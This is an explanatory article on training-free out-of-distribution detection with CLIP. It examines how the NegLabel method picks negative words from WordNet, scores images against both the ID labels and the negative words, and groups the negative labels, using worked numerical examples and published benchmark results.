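# Negative labels from large word lists for detecting unfamiliar images without training

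## The task and the tools it needs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs that belong to none of a classifier's classes. For example, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, a collection of labelled photographs used as a standard test in computer vision, has classes for "zebra" and "gazelle" but not "giraffe". It still assigns one of its 1,000 class names to a photograph of a giraffe, because it can only choose among them. Images that belong to one of the classes are in-distribution (ID), and the class names are the ID labels. The giraffe photograph is out-of-distribution (OOD). A detector should flag OOD images and leave ID images to the classifier.

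The 2025 survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with introducing the term in 2016. Most detectors in the following years needed training images of the known classes, but the negative-label method does not. It starts with a model that can already compare pictures with words, gives it several thousand dictionary words far in meaning from the ID labels, and rejects an image that matches those words better than it matches the labels.

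### What "zero-shot" permits

Researchers call this setting zero-shot. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) define a zero-shot detector as one that uses no ID images, either in training or when it runs. It gets the class names and a pretrained model. A detector with extra training on an unrelated dataset would still be zero-shot under this definition, so "training-free" is the stricter label. The dictionary method is both zero-shot and training-free.

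With no training images, only the list of names defines the known classes, which changes the meaning of "out-of-distribution" (OOD). In older work, an OOD image came from a different distribution than the training data. That definition is no guide for a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images, which almost certainly included giraffes, whether or not "giraffe" is on the list. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines OOD relative to the given names, regardless of the pretraining data. Adding "giraffe" to the list makes a giraffe photograph in-distribution (ID) without any change to the model. The detector's task is to determine whether the list covers an image, and it can use everything the model has learned about things that are not on the list.

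### How CLIP compares an image with a text

The model in nearly all of this work is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained at OpenAI on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, the text encoder turns a string of words into a vector of the same length, and the cosine similarity between the two measures how closely they point the same way:

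$$s(x,t)=\frac{h\cdot e}{\|h\|\,\|e\|}$$

Here $h$ is the vector of image $x$ and $e$ is the vector of text $t$. The similarity ranges from -1 to 1. Training used batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. In each batch, it raised the similarity of the true pairs and lowered that of the roughly one billion wrong pairings.

To classify an image, a user encodes each class name and picks the one most similar to the image. The user normally puts each name in a prompt template, a stock sentence such as "this is a photo of a daisy". *No Token Left Behind* (2022) explains that most texts in CLIP's training were full sentences, so a bare noun is an unusual input. The wording also has a modest effect on detection. When Ming and colleagues averaged the text vectors of five templates, the share of OOD images their detector wrongly accepted fell from 38.17% to 35.23%.

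CLIP's similarities occupy an awkwardly narrow band. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the dictionary method under the name NegLabel, puts typical values at around 0.3 for an image with its own text and around 0.1 for an image with a wrong one. In practice the margin is smaller, because the best wrong name out of 1,000 scores much higher than a typical wrong name. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) shows an ImageNet photograph of a daisy with a similarity of 0.319 to "daisy" and 0.262 to "pinwheel".

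This is partly because image vectors and text vectors lie in separate cones of the space. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that similarities between an image and a text run lower than those between two images or two texts. Researchers still disagree about why the cones stay apart. *Mind the Gap* (2022) links the separation to a low training temperature and mismatched pairs in the data. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) simulated training without the factors that earlier work had identified as causes, still found a gap, and concluded that contrastive training itself produces it. Whatever the cause, a similarity of 0.26 is useful for detection only when compared with the same image's similarities to other texts.

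### Softmax, temperature and the MCM score

The usual way to make that comparison is the softmax, which turns a list of similarities $s_1,\dots,s_K$ into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a small lead counts. In the daisy photograph, "daisy" leads "pinwheel" by 0.057. That lead gives "daisy" 1.06 times the share of "pinwheel" at $\tau=1$, and about 300 times the share at $\tau=0.01$. CLIP learned its temperature during training, starting from 0.07, and Radford and colleagues kept it from going below 0.01.

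Ming and colleagues built the simplest zero-shot detector from this. Their score, maximum concept matching (MCM), is the largest share that any ID label receives:

$$S_{\mathrm{MCM}}(x)=\max_i\,p_i$$

The detector accepts the image as ID if the score reaches a threshold and rejects it otherwise. An image of something on the list, such as a daisy, should resemble one name much more than the rest, while an image with no name on the list should resemble many of them about equally. A proposed explanation for this near-equal resemblance is that contrastive training spreads vectors over a sphere, and evenly spread points in 512 dimensions sit at nearly equal distances from one another.

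Most of their experiments use $\tau=1$, which makes the shares almost equal but still ranks images usefully. With 100 classes, a perfectly even split gives each name 0.010, and the threshold in one of their tests was about 0.011. At this temperature, the score is approximately $\frac{1}{K}e^{s_{\max}-\bar{s}}$, where $s_{\max}$ is the image's highest similarity to any name and $\bar{s}$ is its average similarity to all $K$ names. MCM therefore measures how far the best name stands above the average, so being fairly close to every text does not raise an image's score.

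MCM compares a picture only with the names of the known classes. CLIP could also compare the giraffe photograph with the word "giraffe", which would very likely match better than "zebra", but MCM doesn't include that word. A murky photograph of a real zebra and a sharp photograph of a giraffe can therefore get the same score. Ming and colleagues consider this restriction an advantage, since the detector needs no guesses about what the unknown images will be. Jiang and colleagues think it wastes what CLIP has learned about language.

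### Two measures of success

Papers in this field report two numbers, and an invented set of scores is enough to show how both work. Suppose a detector gives these scores to 20 ID images and 5 OOD images, higher meaning "more likely ID":

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.55, 0.30 |
| OOD | 0.85, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 |

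AUROC is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. The 20 ID images and 5 OOD images form 20 × 5 = 100 pairs. The OOD image at 0.85 scores below 12 of the ID images, the one at 0.60 below 18, the one at 0.40 below 19, and the last two below all 20. So 89 of the 100 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 89%. Guessing would give 50%. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged.

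FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold lets 95% of the ID images through, so lower is better. Here, 95% is 19 of the 20 ID images, which puts the threshold at 0.55. The OOD images at 0.85 and 0.60 pass, so FPR95 is 2 out of 5, or 40%.

A few hard ID images can change FPR95 much more than AUROC. If the ID image at 0.55 had scored 0.35, AUROC would fall by one point to 88%, but the threshold would drop to 0.35, a third OOD image would pass, and FPR95 would rise to 60%. The threshold also depends on scores from ID images, which a user with only class names does not have. FPR95 therefore measures how well a score separates two test sets but does not show where such a user should set the threshold.

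By these measures, the softmax in MCM lowers the error when the list of known classes is long. With ImageNet-1k as the known classes and four collections of OOD images, Ming and colleagues used CLIP-B/16 and got an average FPR95 of 69.08% from the largest raw similarity and 42.74% from MCM. On Stanford-Cars, where every known class is a car, both scores accepted fewer than 0.1% of the OOD images. The length of the list seems to matter a great deal. On the same four collections, MCM's FPR95 was 0.33% for a 10-class subset of ImageNet and 32.58% for a 100-class subset, compared with 42.74% for all 1,000 classes.

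### From known outlier names to a dictionary

The idea of adding words for the unknown images is older than MCM. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) gave CLIP the names of both the known and the outlier classes, applied a softmax over all the names, and used the total probability of the known names as the score. Their main test used the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, as the known classes and the 10 classes of the related collection CIFAR-10 as outliers. This is a near-OOD task because the two collections have similar contents, such as mammals and vehicles. The researchers reached an AUROC of about 96% when they tried the task themselves. CLIP reached 69.49% with the known names alone and 94.68% with the ten outlier names added. For a far-OOD task, where the outliers look nothing like the known classes,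 they used photographs of house numbers, and adding the single word "number" raised AUROC from 93.05% to 99.67%.

Those are large gains for a few words, but the words were the names of the actual outliers. Fort and colleagues were considering applications where someone knows what the outliers are called but has no pictures of them. Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021) considered that unrealistic in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* and used a model to generate the names. Their method, ZOC, trains a caption generator on top of CLIP's image encoder. For each test image, it collects the most probable words at every position of the caption, adds them to the ID labels, and measures the share of softmax probability assigned to the added words.

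One ZOC example is directly relevant to later work. The list contains "airplane", "automobile", "bird", "cat", "deer" and "dog", and the image shows a boat. The caption writer doesn't produce the word "boat", but ZOC still rejects the image because other words from the caption writer fit the picture better than anything on the list. This is only one example, but if loosely related words can match an OOD image better than the ID labels do, a method can reject the image without naming what it shows.

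ZOC has to generate a caption for every image, and Ming and colleagues point out that the caption may contain an ID label or a synonym of one. ZOC also scaled badly. On ImageNet-1k, Jiang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 81.79% for ZOC and 90.82% for MCM, which uses no extra words.

NegLabel, their own method, does not use the caption writer. Its extra words, called negative labels, come from a dictionary and are mainly those whose text vectors lie far from those of the ID labels. They are selected once for each list of classes, before any image arrives. In the same comparison, NegLabel reached an AUROC of 94.21% and an FPR95 of 25.40%, against 43.93% for MCM. Ansari and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with OOD collections chosen to contain fewer images that belong to an ImageNet class. All three methods did worse but ranked in the same order, with AUROCs of 75.24% for ZOC,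 86.04% for MCM and 89.33% for NegLabel.

The dictionary is WordNet, a lexical database of English. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of words that share one meaning. "Car" and "automobile" belong to the same synset, while "crane" belongs to one synset for the bird and another for the machine. Links between noun synsets record which things are kinds of others, so a particular flower is linked to flowers in general, and flowers to plants. WordNet has no such hierarchy for adjectives, which it relates mainly by similarity and opposition. Jiang and colleagues kept the nouns and adjectives, tens of thousands of words, reasoning that most other words either have a noun or adjective counterpart or name nothing specific.

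WordNet suits CLIP because CLIP's training data probably paired many WordNet words with images. Radford and colleagues gathered the images by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 query terms, and they added every WordNet synset missing from the query list. But ImageNet also took its classes from WordNet, so the dictionary includes the ID labels and their subtypes. These need to be removed, and Ansari and colleagues found WordNet's hierarchy unreliable for finding them. It puts "african daisy" on the same level as "daisy" instead of beneath it, and it splits the kinds of mushroom between two branches. WordNet also contains many proper nouns, including "costa rica" and "tobago", and CLIP can match a photograph of an ordinary beach to either name more strongly than to "beach".

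## Choosing words far from the known classes

A good negative label matches OOD images better than it matches ID images. NegLabel finds such words with a selection rule called NegMining, which ranks WordNet's nouns and adjectives by their text distance from the ID labels and keeps the farthest.

### The selection rule

NegMining takes $K$ ID labels and a candidate pool of $C$ words and works in four steps:

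1. The text encoder turns every ID label and every candidate into a vector, with the same prompt template for both. The vector of the $k$-th ID label is $e_k$, and that of the $i$-th candidate is $\tilde e_i$.
2. For each candidate, the rule computes a distance to every ID label, which is the cosine similarity with its sign reversed: $d_{ik}=-\cos(\tilde e_i,e_k)$. A similarity of 0.9 becomes a distance of -0.9, and a similarity of 0.5 becomes -0.5, which is the larger distance.
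3. The rule reduces each candidate's $K$ distances to a single number, their 5th percentile.
4. It sorts the candidates by this number and keeps the $M$ words with the largest values.

In symbols, the third step is

$$d_i=\operatorname{percentile}_{\eta}\big(\{-\cos(\tilde e_i,e_k)\}_{k=1}^{K}\big),\qquad \eta=0.05$$

Setting $\eta=0$ gives the distance to the nearest ID label, and $\eta=0.5$ gives the median distance.

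Jiang and colleagues normally keep 10,000 words. Ansari and colleagues describe the same cut as the 15% of words least similar to the ID labels, which implies a pool of about 67,000. Comparing that pool with 1,000 ID labels requires about 67 million similarity calculations, and the whole selection takes a few minutes on one graphics card. The method selects words by rank rather than by a fixed distance, so keeping more words always admits some that are closer to the ID labels.

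The prompt template has a large effect on performance. Jiang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 25.40% on ImageNet-1k with prompts like "The nice daisy." and 36.78% with prompts like "A photo of a daisy." They attribute the difference partly to word selection, because neutral words shared by all the prompts make the candidates look more similar to the ID labels. But NegLabel also uses the template when it scores images, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference comes from choosing worse words.

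Reimplementations of NegMining should follow the formula, not the detailed listing in the paper's appendix. The listing sorts a candidate's distances from largest to smallest and takes an element near the start, which would be the distance to one of the farthest ID labels. This conflicts with both the formula and the paper's explanation that $\eta=0$ means the minimum distance.

### Why distance between texts stands in for distance to images

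NegLabel compares the words it selects with images, so ideally it would choose words by their distance from ID images, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. A zero-shot detector has no ID images, so they use the ID class names instead and rely on CLIP's training. That training pulled the text "daisy" towards photographs of daisies, so the vector of "daisy" should indicate roughly where those photographs lie, and a word far from it should be far from them too.

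Choosing words far from the known classes works on average. With 10,000 words in each case, NegMining gives an FPR95 of 25.40%, compared with 34.69% for words drawn at random from WordNet.

However, the geometry alone does not guarantee that a word far from a class name is also far from images of that class. An image and its own text typically have a similarity of about 0.3, which is an angle of about 73 degrees. If a candidate's vector is at right angles to the vector of "daisy", the angle between the candidate and a daisy photograph could be anything from 17 to 163 degrees, so their similarity could be anything from 0.95 to -0.95. The candidate could therefore match the photograph much better than "daisy" does. Distance from the class name is a usable substitute for distance from the images only to the extent that the two happen to go together in CLIP.

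Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, argue that there is a systematic reason to doubt NegMining, which ranks the whole dictionary by the distance between texts. CLIP's training objective compares images with texts but never texts with each other, so this distance is a by-product of training. In one of their examples, an ImageNet picture of a triceratops matched "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than it matched "triceratops". They also found ID images for which no single negative label matched better than the correct name, but many moderately similar labels, such as "genus lepidobotrys" and "dwarf golden chinkapin", together outweighed it.

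NegMining has another weakness that more accurate distances to ID images would not fix. It checks only that a word is far from the known classes, but a useful word must also be close to some OOD images. Jiang and colleagues found that the words at the top of their ranking are far from OOD images too, and that a list of only the first 100 separates ID from OOD images barely better than guessing.

### How much ID images improve the selection

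Xu and colleagues also measured what the substitution costs, by building a selection rule that does use ID images. For each class, they take 16 images from the training set and average their vectors to get a typical image vector $p_i$. They then compute how far the class's own name lies from it:

$$d_i^{\text{base}}=1-\cos(e_i,p_i)$$

A candidate with text vector $e$ qualifies only if it lies farther from the typical image of every class than that class's own name does, that is, if $1-\cos(e,p_i)>d_i^{\text{base}}$ for all $i$. Among the words that qualify, the rule keeps those with the largest total excess:

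$$D(e)=\sum_{i=1}^{C}\big[(1-\cos(e,p_i))-d_i^{\text{base}}\big]$$

Here $C$ is the number of known classes. Under the first condition, a single class is enough to disqualify a word. For example, if the typical daisy photograph resembles "african daisy" more than "daisy", then "african daisy" is rejected, however far it is from the other 999 classes.

Replacing NegMining with this selection while keeping the rest of NegLabel lowered average FPR95 from 25.40% to 24.12% and raised AUROC from 94.21% to 94.56%. Xu and colleagues made the same replacement in two versions of their full method, which adds further negative vectors made from the test images. FPR95 fell from 20.84% to 19.99% in one version and from 14.76% to 14.04% in the other. Using real ID images to choose the words therefore lowered FPR95 by about one point each time, which suggests that choosing them by text distance instead sacrifices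 little performance on this benchmark.

The first of these comparisons may understate the gain. Its 25.40% is identical to the published NegLabel result with 10,000 words, whereas Xu and colleagues set their own method to 2,000. NegMining with 2,000 words has an FPR95 of 30.42%. If the 24.12% came from 2,000 words, then using the images gave a slightly better result with a list one-fifth as long.

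Xu and colleagues call their method zero-shot because CLIP gets no further training. The method does use ID images, however, so it is not zero-shot under Miyai and colleagues' stricter definition, which excludes any use of them. Four images per class were enough to beat the closest earlier method, although a single image was not a reliable guide to its class.

### The percentile and isolated classes

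Jiang and colleagues measure a word's distance from the ID labels by the 5th percentile of its distances to them, rather than the distance to the nearest label. They chose this because some ID labels are outliers, far from all the others, and under a nearest-label rule a single outlier could disqualify a word that is far from nearly every other label. They kept the percentile low because the labels closest to a word are the most likely to share its meaning.

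With 1,000 classes, the 5th percentile is roughly the distance to the 50th-nearest ID label. The word's rank stays the same however close the 49 nearest labels are. This makes little difference for a word about dogs, because ImageNet-1k has more than a hundred dog breeds and the 50th-nearest label is probably still a dog. But ImageNet-1k has very few flowers. For a kind of daisy, the 50th-nearest label is probably quite unlike a flower, so the word looks distant and can pass the selection.

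An invented example with five ID labels shows the effect. Suppose that the known classes are "daisy" and four dog breeds, and that two candidates have these similarities to them:

| Candidate | daisy | beagle | pug | husky | poodle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| african daisy | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| kennel | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

"Kennel" ranks higher than "african daisy" when distance is measured to the nearest label, at -0.72 against -0.92. "African daisy" ranks higher when distance is measured to the second-nearest label, at -0.60 against -0.71. The second rule leaves out the nearest label, which is the only one that matters for "african daisy". Photographs of daisies will match "african daisy" very well, so the detector may reject them as OOD.

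This is an inference from the formula, since Jiang and colleagues report no such case. But Ansari and colleagues did find "african daisy" among the negative labels of CSP, a 2024 extension of NegLabel, when "daisy" was an ID label. They blame the reliance on text similarity, which does not capture whether one label is a subtype of another. The percentile probably makes that problem worse for classes with few neighbours.

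A high value of $d_i$ shows only that about 95% of the ID labels are at least that far from the candidate word. The rule does not protect the remaining 5%, or 50 classes out of 1,000. This undercuts the claim by Jiang and colleagues, in the paper's appendix, that their strategy guarantees a substantial margin between the negative labels and every ID label. The "outlier" labels are still ID classes, and the detector should accept their images as readily as those of any other class.

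The extreme case is a candidate word that is itself an ID label. "Daisy" is in WordNet, and its similarity to the ID label "daisy" is 1. The nearest-label rule would rank it last and drop it, but under the percentile rule that match is one of the 49 ignored, so "daisy" could end up on both lists. A daisy photograph would then match the negative label exactly as well as the ID label.

Jiang and colleagues define negative labels as words outside the ID label set, and Xu and colleagues describe the two sets as having no word in common. However, neither algorithm listing in the NegLabel paper includes a step to delete the ID labels from the candidate pool. The code that Jiang and colleagues released computes the negative labels from the ID labels and the WordNet files, and they do not supply a finished list for users to inspect. It is safer to delete exact matches before ranking. This takes little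 computation but leaves synonyms and subtypes in the pool, and the percentile rule can still select those words as negative labels when their class is isolated.

### What the percentile does to the error rate

Jiang and colleagues tested 24 values of $\eta$ with ImageNet-1k as the known classes. Their OOD images came from four collections: iNaturalist, which here supplies photographs of plants, SUN and Places, which contain scenes, and Textures, which contains surface patterns. These are the FPR95 values, in percent, for some of the settings:

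| Distance used | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2.08 | 21.14 | 36.91 | 47.09 | 26.81 |
| 5th percentile | 1.91 | 20.53 | 35.59 | 43.56 | 25.40 |
| 50th percentile | 1.95 | 20.73 | 35.94 | 43.90 | 25.63 |
| 70th percentile | 2.14 | 21.01 | 36.10 | 43.49 | 25.69 |
| 95th percentile | 4.88 | 24.39 | 36.25 | 46.81 | 28.08 |

The 5th percentile gives the lowest average, 25.40%, but every setting from the 2nd to the 70th percentile averages at most 25.82%. The 15th percentile, for example, averages 25.45%. These differences are too small to make the 5th percentile special or to give users a reason to tune this setting.

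The median does surprisingly well for a rule that ignores the nearest 499 labels, probably because different percentiles select mostly the same words. Text vectors lie in a fairly narrow cone, so a word near its edge, such as the Latin name of an obscure plant genus, is far from nearly all the ID labels and would rank high at any of these percentiles. If so, NegMining selects largely for words that are unusual in general, and the position of any particular ID label has only a small effect on the list. Comparing the word lists at different percentiles would settle this, but Jiang and colleagues report only the error rates.

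The flat curve is weak evidence about collisions with isolated classes. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes, so daisies make up 0.1% of it. FPR95 allows the detector to reject 5% of ID images. If one bad word caused it to reject every daisy, rejections from the other 999 classes would have to fall to about 4.9% of the total, and the threshold would barely move. The damage would show up in the average only if it affected dozens of classes. Finding damage to a single class would require counting rejections class by class.

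The percentile rule's advantage over the minimum distance may also come partly from rejecting images that the detector should accept. More than 60% of the advantage comes from Textures, where FPR95 falls from 47.09% to 43.56%. Some Textures categories closely resemble ImageNet-1k classes, as "honeycombed" does "honeycomb". The minimum rule would rank "honeycombed" very low as a negative label, while the percentile rule might keep it and so reject more of these pictures. That is an improvement only if the pictures really are OOD, and Ansari and colleagues cite a manual check in which 25.6% of the sampled Textures images belonged to an ImageNet class.

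All of these results concern 1,000 classes. With 200 classes, the 5th percentile is roughly the distance to the 10th-nearest label, and with 20 it is about the distance to the nearest or second-nearest. Jiang and colleagues also tested NegLabel on seven smaller sets of classes. In five of them, including 200 bird species and 101 kinds of food, average FPR95 was 0.40% or less, which left little room for a different percentile to improve it. There was more room for improvement on a 20-class subset of ImageNet (2.22%) and a 100-class subset (12.84%), but they report comparing percentiles only for the full 1,000 classes.

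### The nearest-label rule in NegAS

More recently, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) went back to the nearest label in *NegAS*, which applies negative labels to object detection. In this task, a model draws boxes around objects in a picture and must detect when a box contains something outside the known classes. They found that many of the words NegLabel takes from its dictionary were meaningless, so they asked a large language model for candidates instead.

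For each candidate $c_i$, they compute its highest similarity to any ID label and subtract it from 1:

$$d_i=1-\max_{j}\cos(\tilde e_i,e_j)$$

They keep the 20 candidates with the largest $d_i$. Apart from the added 1, which doesn't affect the order, this is NegMining with $\eta=0$. According to one caption in the paper, the method instead sorts candidates by their minimum similarity to the ID labels, which is their similarity to the farthest label. In the invented example, "african daisy" and "kennel" both have a minimum similarity of 0.55, so the caption's rule would rank them equally. The equation must be the intended version, because Zhang and colleagues say the purpose is to discard words that overlap with an ID label, and they give "school bus" as an example of a discarded word.

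The nearest-label rule suits their setting. Their two sets of known classes have 20 and 10 members, so a percentile would have few labels to summarise. With only 20 negative labels, a single bad one makes up 5% of the list. Objections based on outliers are also weaker when every class is important enough to protect individually.

Before this ranking, Zhang and colleagues apply a filter that seems to conflict with that of Xu and colleagues. They average the image vectors of each known class and keep only candidates whose similarity to at least one average exceeds 0.5. (CLIP's raw image-text similarities rarely get that high, so the figure presumably refers to a rescaled measure.) Zhang and colleagues want words for things that look like the known objects but mean something else, whereas Xu and colleagues discard words that lie too close to ID images. The two aims are compatible in principle,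 because a word can resemble the images of a class enough to be relevant but less than the class's own name does. However, NegAS does not check the second condition and relies on text distance to meet it.

The experiments in *NegAS* do not show whether the nearest-label rule itself helps. Zhang and colleagues compared their 20 words with 20 chosen by NegLabel's procedure and got a lower FPR95 on both OOD collections, 9.9% against 11.7% on the first and 23.3% against 42.4% on the second. But the lists differ in word source and image filter as well as ranking. The lead also depends on the number of words. With 30 words each, NegLabel's procedure did better on the first collection, at 12.0% against 15.5%, and the gap on the second shrank to less than three points.

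## Scoring an image against both lists

Once NegMining has chosen the negative labels, NegLabel compares each new image with the $K$ ID labels and the $M$ negative labels and turns these similarities into a single score. Jiang and colleagues apply a softmax to both lists together and add up the shares of the ID labels:

$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{\cos(h,e_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{\cos(h,e_i)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{\cos(h,\tilde e_j)/\tau}}$$

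As before, $h$ is the image vector, and $e_i$ and $\tilde e_j$ are the vectors of the ID and negative labels. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the image is more likely to be ID. Fort and colleagues used the same formula with the names of the actual outliers and a temperature of 1, which NegLabel lowers to 0.01.

Here are two invented images, scored with two ID labels and four negative labels at $\tau=0.01$:

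| Image | Similarities to ID labels | Similarities to negative labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.30, 0.22 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.20, 0.18 | 0.997 |
| OOD | 0.23, 0.22 | 0.29, 0.24, 0.20, 0.18 | 0.003 |

At this temperature, every 0.01 of similarity multiplies a label's weight by about 2.7. If the first image's best ID label has a weight of 1, its best negative label weighs 0.0025, and all four negative labels together weigh 0.0027. In the second image, if the negative label at 0.29 has a weight of 1, the two ID labels together weigh 0.0034. At $\tau=1$, the two images would score 0.345 and 0.333, still in the right order but very close together.

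### Why the score adds up the ID labels

MCM uses only the best ID label, which lowers the score when two known classes look alike. Suppose a photograph of a husky has a similarity of 0.28 to both "husky" and "Alaskan malamute", and its best negative label reaches 0.27. The NegLabel score, which counts both breeds in the numerator, is 0.84. With only one breed in the numerator, it would be 0.42, even though the photograph clearly shows a known class.

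Jiang and colleagues give the example of an ImageNet photograph of a husky in a shark costume. CLIP classifies it as "great white shark" and also confuses the two dog breeds. All three names are ID labels, so the sum stays high and the detector accepts the image despite the wrong classification. A high NegLabel score means that the ID list probably covers the image, but CLIP may still have picked the wrong class from it.

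On ImageNet-1k without grouping, the sum has a slightly higher AUROC than the best label alone (93.76% against 93.46%) but also a slightly higher, and so worse, FPR95 (28.19% against 27.48%). Jiang and colleagues call the sum better, which is true only of AUROC. The best label alone accepts fewer OOD images from Places and Textures but more from iNaturalist and SUN.

The sum should help most on images that CLIP classifies poorly. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the ID photographs with black-and-white sketches of the same classes, NegLabel's FPR95 rose only from 25.40% to 27.42%, while MCM's rose from 43.93% to 70.13%. They credit the sum, but MCM also lacks negative labels, and they report no result on the sketches for NegLabel with the best label alone. The choice between the sum and the best label is also unsettled in practice. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee,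 Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual score as the best ID label divided by the total over both lists.

Adding up the ID labels also has a drawback when the list is long, because many weak matches can outweigh a strong one. A thousand ID labels at similarity 0.20 together contribute 0.91 times as much as one negative label at 0.27. An OOD image with those similarities and no other negative matches would score 0.48, although its best match by far is a negative label.

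### Splitting the negative labels into groups

The same problem is worse on the negative side, where NegLabel normally has 10,000 words. One accidental match can give an ID image a low score. If an image has a similarity of 0.30 to its correct label and 0.31 to one negative label, and all other similarities are negligible, its score is only 0.27.

Grouping limits this damage. Jiang and colleagues divide the negative labels into $G$ groups of equal size, discard any remainder, score the image against each group separately and average the results. If $P$ is the total weight of the ID labels and $N_g$ is the total weight of the negative labels in group $g$, the grouped score is

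$$S_{\text{group}}(x)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{P}{P+N_g}$$

With two groups, the one containing the stray label scores 0.27 and the other scores almost 1, so the average is 0.63. With 100 groups, 99 score almost 1, so the average is 0.99.

Grouping changes the ranking of images only when some images have negative weight spread unevenly over the groups. If the weight is spread evenly, each group gets $N/G$ and the score becomes $P/(P+N/G)$, which is higher than the ungrouped score but ranks such images in the same order. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order, so any improvement in them must come from images whose negative weight is concentrated in some of the groups.

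Splitting 10,000 mined words into 100 groups instead of keeping them in one lowers FPR95 from 28.19% to 25.40% and raises AUROC from 93.76% to 94.21%. Results improve on all four OOD collections, and FPR95 drops most on Places, from 40.35% to 35.59%. Grouping can also make up for a much shorter list. When Jiang and colleagues used only ten of the 100 groups, or 1,000 words, FPR95 averaged 27.48%, lower than with all 10,000 words in a single group.

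With words drawn at random from WordNet, grouping hardly helps, with FPR95 falling only from 34.82% to 34.69%. Jiang and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that grouping removes coincidental matches. A random list contains more words that fit ID images, which should give grouping more to correct, but these matches are probably too common for it to help much. If an ID image matches a synonym, a broader term and several related words, they fall into different groups, so averaging can't limit their effect to one group.

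### What grouping costs

Grouping can't distinguish a stray match from a correct one. If an OOD image matches a single negative label, that match may be the only evidence against it, and with 100 groups it can lower the score by at most 0.01. The table compares the ID image above with an OOD image that has a similarity of 0.23 to its best ID label and 0.29 to one negative label, all others being negligible:

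| Groups | ID image with one stray match | OOD image with one correct match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.634 | 0.501 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.990 |

The ID image still scores higher, but other ID images may not. For example, an ID image with a similarity of 0.27 to its correct label and 0.23 to one negative label in each of the 100 groups gets a grouped score of 0.982, which ranks it below the OOD image. Without grouping, the ranking would be correct, with scores of 0.35 for this ID image and 0.002 for the OOD image.

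Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TINS*, prove that in general, for a fixed total negative weight, the grouped score is lower when the weight is spread more evenly over the groups. Suppose the ID labels have a total weight of 1, and the negative labels have a total weight of 2 and are divided into two groups. An even split gives a score of 0.50, while putting all the negative weight in one group gives 0.67. An OOD image that matches only one negative label is the most concentrated case, so grouping helps least in rejecting it.

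Yang and colleagues therefore shuffle the negative labels before grouping them, and report that this helps. Shuffling tends to put related words such as "giraffe" and "okapi" in different groups, where each can lower a separate score. It doesn't help with an image that matches only one word. Jiang and colleagues probably mix their words too, since they describe their groups as independent and identically distributed, and single groups of 100 words perform almost equally well in their tests. Groups taken in order from the NegMining ranking would perform less evenly, because the first 100 words in that ranking barely separate ID from OOD images.

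On this benchmark, detecting an OOD image seems rarely to depend on a single matching word. When the number of groups increases from 50 to 1,000, the largest drop in score that one word can cause shrinks from 0.02 to 0.001, but average FPR95 rises only from 25.51% to 25.82%. The rise is larger on Textures, from 43.56% to 44.95%, while FPR95 falls slightly on iNaturalist and SUN.

Most OOD images match the ID labels poorly, so a mediocre negative label is enough to outscore those labels. If an image's best ID label is at 0.23 and every group contains one word at 0.24, the grouped score is 0.27. An ID image with a similarity of 0.30 to its own label would score 0.998 against the same words. In the OOD examples that Jiang and colleagues examined, CLIP often spread its weight over several negative labels rather than one. Grouping works well for such images but poorly in applications where each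 unknown object has exactly one good match in the dictionary.

Grouping also leaves the stray words on the list. Later methods, including one by Ansari and colleagues, change the score to correct for the matches these words cause.

### Setting the threshold

The only rule Jiang and colleagues give for setting the threshold is the one used to compute FPR95, which requires ID images. Someone who has only the class names can therefore score an image with their method but has no rule for choosing the threshold.

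How strict a threshold of 0.5 is depends on how many labels there are, even though 0.5 looks natural as the point where the two lists have equal weight. Suppose an image is equally similar to all 1,000 ID labels and all 10,000 negative labels. Its ungrouped score is 1,000/11,000, or 0.09. If the negative labels are split into 100 groups, each comparison involves only 100 of them, and the score is 1,000/1,100, or 0.91. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore reject the image without grouping and accept it with grouping.

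Yang and colleagues had to deal with this because their method adds negative vectors while it runs. Under the original formula, each addition lowers the scores of all later images, so a fixed threshold gradually rejects more ID images. They replace a group's total negative weight with its average weight multiplied by the number of ID labels:

$$N_g\;\rightarrow\;\frac{K}{|g|}\sum_{j\in g}e^{\cos(h,\tilde e_j)/\tau}$$

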